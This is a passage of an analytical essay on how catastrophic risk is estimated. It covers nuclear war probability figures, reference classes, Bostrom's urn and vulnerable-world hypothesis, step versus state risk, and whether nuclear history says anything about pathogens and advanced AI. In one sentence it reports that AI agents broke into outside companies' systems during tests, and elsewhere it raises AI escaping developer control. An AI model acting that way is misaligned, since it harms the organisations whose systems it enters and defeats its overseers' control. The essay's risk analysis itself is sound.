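| Security experts, 2015 | Expert opinion | US–Russia nuclear exchange within 20 years | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Forecasts | Deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | 0.40% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Average of several sources | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% |
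| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Average of several sources | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |

Some of these figures contradict each other if they describe the same period. A US–Russia nuclear war that starts by mistake is only one kind of US–Russia nuclear war, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Yet Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's median for war by mistake is almost four times the security experts' estimate for all kinds. Different periods may explain part of the gap, because models built on Cold War incidents describe a more dangerous time than the one the experts had in mind. If so, neither estimate can safely be applied to the present. The surveys and forecasts also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

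The 0.38 percent from Rethink Priorities obscures this disagreement because it is the plain average of three estimates: 0.9 percent from the model of accidental war, 0.24 percent from the security experts and 0.01 percent derived from the superforecasters. The 0.9 percent estimate makes up more than three-quarters of the total, although it covers only accidents. A geometric mean, which suits figures that differ by factors of ten, would give about 0.13 percent. Rodriguez warns that her results are "deceptively precise".

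Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of catastrophe and found no single best method. They rate simple models that extrapolate from past events low for rigor, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. In one example they cite, two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza used the same model of this kind but differed by a factor of more than ten million. They rate fault trees, which map how failures combine, somewhat higher for rigor but still low for handling of uncertainty.

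They recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. For nuclear war, these methods could be most useful for estimating the chance that each of the 60 listed incidents would have ended in war, which the list doesn't include. A panel could estimate separately whether Savitsky would have fired, whether Petrov's superiors would have believed the alarm, and what the two governments would have done next. The experts would still be working from conflicting accounts of B-59, but readers could at least see which step the panel disagreed about.

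## Which history is the right comparison for a new technology?

The nuclear record contains incidents that experts can argue about, such as those involving Petrov and Savitsky. For a technology with little or no record of its own, a forecaster has to borrow a frequency from other past cases. The choice of those cases, the reference class, can change the answer more than any refinement of the statistics. No invention has wiped out humanity so far. Applying one formula to that history gives a 1, 28, 62 or 90 percent chance that an invention will do so in the next century, depending only on how the forecaster measures the past.

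### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

One option is to count the disasters that have killed a large share of humanity. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, which works out to about a 2 percent chance of such an event starting each year. The true rate may be higher, because historians have probably missed many early disasters. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer.

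Steinhardt estimates a 0.2 percent chance per year of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity. He bases this on a curve rather than a direct count of such events. Among events that killed at least 1 percent of people, he found that frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people killed, so an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. The curve overstates the frequency of smaller disasters. It implies that one killing 0.1 percent would happen every five years, but he found about one every twelve. Extending the curve to the whole population would give a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 5,000, which Steinhardt does not claim. At that rate, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 10^17 chance of lasting 200,000 years.

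All the events on Steinhardt's list were wars, famines or epidemics, and a new technology was not the direct cause of any of them. He concludes that novelty alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe, since people have invented many things without causing one. He would instead ask what a technology has in common with the things that did kill millions. Those either began on a huge scale, like a change in climate, or could reach one by copying themselves or through the coordination of large groups of people. Engineered pathogens share the ability to copy themselves. AI systems can also be copied, adapt quickly to new data, and might learn to coordinate.

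He also looked at the extinction of other species. The fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years. At that rate, about 4 percent of mammals would have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34 percent did. Human hunters were probably the main cause in much of the world. The losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people and had time to develop defenses.

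If we class advanced AI with steam engines and telephones, the historical record contains no catastrophes, but the record is very bad if we class it with the arrival of a new predator. Steinhardt notes that an invading species is most dangerous when it does not depend on its victims for its own survival. The predator comparison therefore fits only AI systems that could manage without people. Nobody has built such a system, and today's systems need people to build their chips and keep the electricity on.

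*Apocalypse AI* (Shermer, 2017) uses past predictions of the apocalypse as its reference class, none of which has come true. This is a poor class for judging any particular warning, because anyone relying on it would dismiss an engineer who has found a fault as readily as a prophet who read the date in a dream, even if the engineer was right. Reassuring predictions have also failed. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

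### Six in a trillion

Wars are a narrower class than catastrophes in general, and they can produce a far lower figure. Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, puts the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year for the period from 2025 to 2050. He combines two estimates by taking their geometric mean. One extrapolates from deaths in past wars and gives 6.4 × 10^-14 a year for extinction through any war. The other follows a nuclear war step by step:

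0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10^-6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-10

The first number is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, which Grilo takes from forecasters on the website Metaculus. The second is the chance that the war puts enough soot into the air to leave the world unable to feed itself, even if people share food equally. The one in a million is the chance that such a famine kills everyone.

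Grilo puts the yearly chance of a detonation at 1.3 percent, slightly higher than Hellman's 1 percent for a major nuclear war. Anyone who cites his result as evidence that governments have nuclear weapons under control has misread it. His first two steps imply a 0.055 percent chance each year of a war that leaves the world short of food, or about 5 percent over a century.

The last step provides most of the reassurance and is the hardest to defend. Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. But that is the chance that a species dies out in an ordinary year, and the calculation requires the chance that ours dies out during a worldwide famine after a nuclear war. People are resourceful, and the true figure may still be tiny, but the typical lifespan of a mammal species gives little reason to think so.

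His extrapolation from war deaths is just as sensitive, in this case to the choice of curve. He fitted about a hundred kinds of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years between 1816 and 2014 and took the median result. He estimates that war killed about 0.3 percent of humanity in the worst of those years, so the curves must be extended to a death toll more than 300 times larger to reach extinction. Nearly all of them fit the known deaths well, but they give very different probabilities of extinction. A power law, the kind of curve that Clauset used for the sizes of wars, gives about 0.012 percent a year, while another standard curve gives exactly zero.

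Grilo prefers the median because a few high estimates would dominate an average. He adds that a power law must fail eventually, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. But the curves are competing theories about the same world. When we don't know which is right, the chance of extinction is the average of their estimates, weighted by how plausible each curve is. Giving the power law a weight of only 1 percent makes the risk of extinction from war at least one in a million a year, about 200,000 times Grilo's final figure.

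In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism to show how weak such extensions can be. Researchers had compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls followed a clear trend across three orders of magnitude. Extending the trend across seven more, to the whole human race, gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal recommends not taking that number very seriously, because the answer could be a thousand times lower if the line curved down very slightly, and its slope had already changed a good deal during the 50 years. titotal was not writing about Grilo, whose data reach much closer to extinction, but the objection still applies to a curve that has to be extended by a factor of 300.

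Another objection is that future wars will differ in kind from past ones because weapons keep getting more destructive. Grilo replies that they have not done so lately. The area that the nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since its peak in 1962, and military spending shrank as a share of the world economy from 1960 to 2000 and has been fairly steady since. This is a good reply to the claim that the nuclear threat keeps growing. However, a tenth of the 1962 arsenal is still vastly more destructive than anything available for most of the period since 1816, and the area that bombs can destroy doesn't measure what a pathogen could do.

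People who avoid explicit reference classes may use one anyway. titotal describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

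### Balls in an urn

A history of deaths leaves out the inventions that killed nobody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, and none has been black. Bostrom thinks this was due to luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that people can't un-invent a technology.

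RobertHarling applied Laplace's rule of succession to the urn, counting a ball as black if it leads to human extinction. After n draws without a black ball, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m will be black, but deciding what counts as a draw is difficult.

| One draw | Draws so far (n) | Draws in the next century (m) | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
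| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

The answer is roughly the next century's share of all the draws up to its end. Counted in years since farming began, that share is 1 percent (100 of 10,100). It is much larger when counted by economic output, because the world now has far more people than in 1750 and each produces far more. By that measure, the answer is 90 percent if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and about 75 percent if it stops growing today.

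The right comparison depends on which quantity rises in step with invention. Economic output is probably a better guide than the number of years elapsed, since people invented more in the past 250 years than in the 250 years before farming. But output also includes much that isn't invention, such as haircuts and houses. A count of scientists, patents or published papers would give another answer, and I know of no neutral way to choose.

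All four answers also assume Laplace's uniform prior, and a more sensible prior would lower them. RobertHarling worries that they may instead be too low, because technology grows more powerful and the black balls may therefore lie deeper in the urn. Thousands of harmless early draws would then be weak evidence about later ones.

An urn with only two colors of ball also leaves out most of what matters about nuclear weapons. RobertHarling uses the same all-or-nothing reading when he counts the hydrogen bomb and the bicycle alike because neither caused extinction. Most technologies are neither harmless nor fatal, and Bostrom calls the atomic bomb a grey ball, between those extremes.

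A technology can also become more or less dangerous after it is invented. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had enough nuclear weapons that could survive an attack to be sure of striking back. Before then, Bostrom notes, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Nuclear weapons were therefore more dangerous in 1955 than in 1970. Similarly, vaccines make natural and engineered diseases less dangerous, while cheaper laboratory equipment might make them more dangerous.

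Defenders of open technological progress argue that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should draw quickly and many at a time, so that the antidotes arrive early. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. Drawing one at a time gives a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes out before its antidote. Drawing five at a time lowers this to 28 percent, because the two may come out together.

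The argument works less well with several black balls. If there are ten, each with its own antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing every antidote before its black ball. The outcome then depends largely on how long a civilization can survive while it looks for the missing antidotes. With nuclear weapons, it had nearly twenty years between Hiroshima and the secure arsenals of the mid-1960s. A pathogen that spread around the world in weeks would leave much less time.

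### If the bomb had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough to make one.

In the "easy nukes" story, Szilard realizes that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would make students wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. Some people would still be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happens. The optimistic version ends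 with abandoned cities and constant police raids.

This story differs from real history only in its physics; its people are no worse and its governments no more foolish. Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The real nuclear record therefore partly reflects the physics of uranium, and to that extent it cannot show how well people would manage a weapon that was easy to make.

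Bostrom adds two intermediate cases. In one, five moderately skilled people can build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In the other, the same five people can, in the same time, make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, and he expects civilization to fall within a few years. The cases differ only in how far the damage from one success spreads.

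*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) shows how much the difficulty of building nuclear weapons depended on the fissile material. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The energy in a bomb is cheap by comparison. Electricity equivalent to a kiloton of explosive energy would cost around $50,000, and a modern American bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton. The paper also reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a crude weapon would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had plutonium oxide. Nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium oxide, and an international treaty controls its distribution.

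Bostrom's broader hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some invention will almost certainly devastate civilization unless states become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether this is true. As a safeguard against the worst cases, he considers real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere.

The obvious objection is that a world government with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the worst killings in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population without any new technology. A government that watched everyone would also want powerful weapons and AI to keep itself in power, and nobody could stop it from misusing them. Bostrom says he has identified a reason for stronger policing but has not shown that it would be desirable overall. His critics seem right that the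 risks of total surveillance need estimating as much as the risks it is meant to prevent, though their argument doesn't count against narrower measures, such as controls on plutonium.

### Plutonium, pathogens and AI models

Four features helped governments manage nuclear weapons. The material was scarce, states controlled it, they could see much of what other states did, and each government had reason to fear retaliation. The nuclear record is a better comparison for a technology that shares more of these features.

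| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium for each bomb | Very little, since a pathogen multiplies | Many advanced chips to train a leading model, far fewer to run a copy |
| State control | Nine states | States, universities and companies | Mainly companies |
| Visibility | Large plants and detectable tests | Ordinary laboratories | Large data centers, but copies are easy to hide |
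| Deterrence | Strong between states that can strike back | Weak if nobody can trace the release | May restrain developers, but not a system acting against their wishes |

For pathogens, the barrier is skill rather than scarce material, and the 2026 laboratory trial with novices suggests that this barrier is real. But a government cannot lock up and count a skill as it can plutonium. People keep the skills they learn, and universities teach more people every year.

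Nuclear weapons are the better comparison for an AI model while it is being trained, and pathogens are better afterwards. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips in a few large buildings, which a government could find and inspect. Once a developer has published the model or a thief has stolen it, other people can copy it at almost no cost. Controls on chips therefore limit who can train new models, but not who can use a model that has already been published or stolen.

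Visibility matters because states can respond only to what they know about. Nuclear plants and tests are hard to hide, but the source of a pandemic can stay in dispute for decades. An inspector could count an AI company's chips and still not know what its newest model can do. Even the developers are sometimes surprised, as they were when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

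Even deterrence between nuclear states depended on fortunate circumstances. Submarines are hard to find, so a government that attacked first would expect retaliation from them. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and nobody can detect a missile launch. Whoever struck first there might escape almost unharmed, so each side's fear of the other could easily start a war. Deterrence works poorly against pathogens because the victims may not know whom to punish, and a group that wants to destroy civilization would not mind being punished. A government still has one reason to hold back, because a contagious disease could spread to its own people.

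Some differences favor the newer technologies. There is very little defense against a nuclear explosion once it happens, but doctors can treat a disease, develop a vaccine and isolate the sick. Developers can also correct or withdraw a faulty AI system, provided that they still control it. But pathogens are less scarce, less visible and less tightly controlled by states than nuclear weapons, and so are AI models once copies are in circulation. A low rate of nuclear war therefore gives little reason to expect a similarly low rate of disaster from pathogens or AI.

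### Dangers that people meet once

Measuring danger per year, per person or per dollar assumes that it builds up with time or activity, which is not true of all dangers. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, confirmed them.

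Teller worried about a *step risk*, which people face once, when they make a transition. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a condition does, in this case the existence of hostile states with nuclear weapons. Scouras is describing a state risk when he warns that a low yearly risk of nuclear war leads to near certainty of war over time unless the risk decreases.

A state risk adds to the cumulative hazard H every year, whereas a step risk adds to it only once. If the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been 1 percent, H would have risen by about 0.01 on the day of the test and not at all afterwards. Dividing that 1 percent by the three years of the project would give a rate of a third of a percent a year, which would be useless for forecasting 1946.

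The distinction also affects whether waiting is wise. Bostrom supposes that the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. Waiting would have removed the step risk, but it would also have meant ten more years in a world at war, where Germany might have built the bomb first. If the risk of an equal disaster in that world was above about 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years would have been worse than running the test. People who want to slow a dangerous transition and people who want to hurry through it often disagree about which of these two risks is larger.

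Getting through one step safely is also weak evidence that the next will be safe. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

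People often class advanced AI as a step risk because they most fear a single transition to systems more capable than any human. If that transition carries a 10 percent risk, the risk is the same whether the transition takes two years or twenty, unless developers use the extra time to make it safer. This kind of risk therefore doesn't correspond to any yearly rate from nuclear history.

In practice, though, developers approach the transition through a series of models. If each of 20 new models carried a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10 percent. With a steady pace of releases this looks like a yearly risk, but it depends on the number of models, so releasing the same 20 twice as fast would double the yearly risk and leave the total unchanged. One cannot safely apply Laplace's rule to the models that have caused no catastrophe, because each new model can do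 more than the last. AI also carries a state risk, because people can keep misusing a powerful model for as long as they have it.

### "It can't happen"

In 1940 *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article reassuring readers about nuclear chain reactions. A French team had placed a large mass of uranium under water and found that a reaction started but soon died out, because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The team cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

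Anders Sandberg, who discusses the article in *Don't Worry*, accepts that it honestly described what people knew. The experiment was sound, but engineers could change the conditions. They made a reactor by slowing the neutrons down, and a bomb by using materials that fast neutrons can split. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities five years after the article appeared.

Sandberg suggests that an argument from "it has not happened" can be extended to new circumstances only if the conditions cannot change, the result extends smoothly to the new conditions, or the impossible thing is what would make the danger real. He uses AI to show why the impossibility must be relevant to the danger. AI systems may always make things up, but people do too and can still be dangerous.

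Nielsen imagines a planet where conditions have never changed. Its air is carbon dioxide and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to release oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole desert alight. The inhabitants would have learned nothing about that experiment from thousands of years without a fire. Nielsen argues more broadly that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands them can make a dangerous one directly.

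How well the nuclear record meets Sandberg's conditions depends on the technology. The record probably extends to a tenth nuclear state with hidden missiles and a cautious government, although Sagan's examples show that even this is uncertain. It might extend to another weapon that only a few states could build and that all of them could detect. It doesn't extend smoothly from nine governments to 180,000 researchers, and the fear of retaliation that may have restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev doesn't make a careful scientist less likely to drop a flask.
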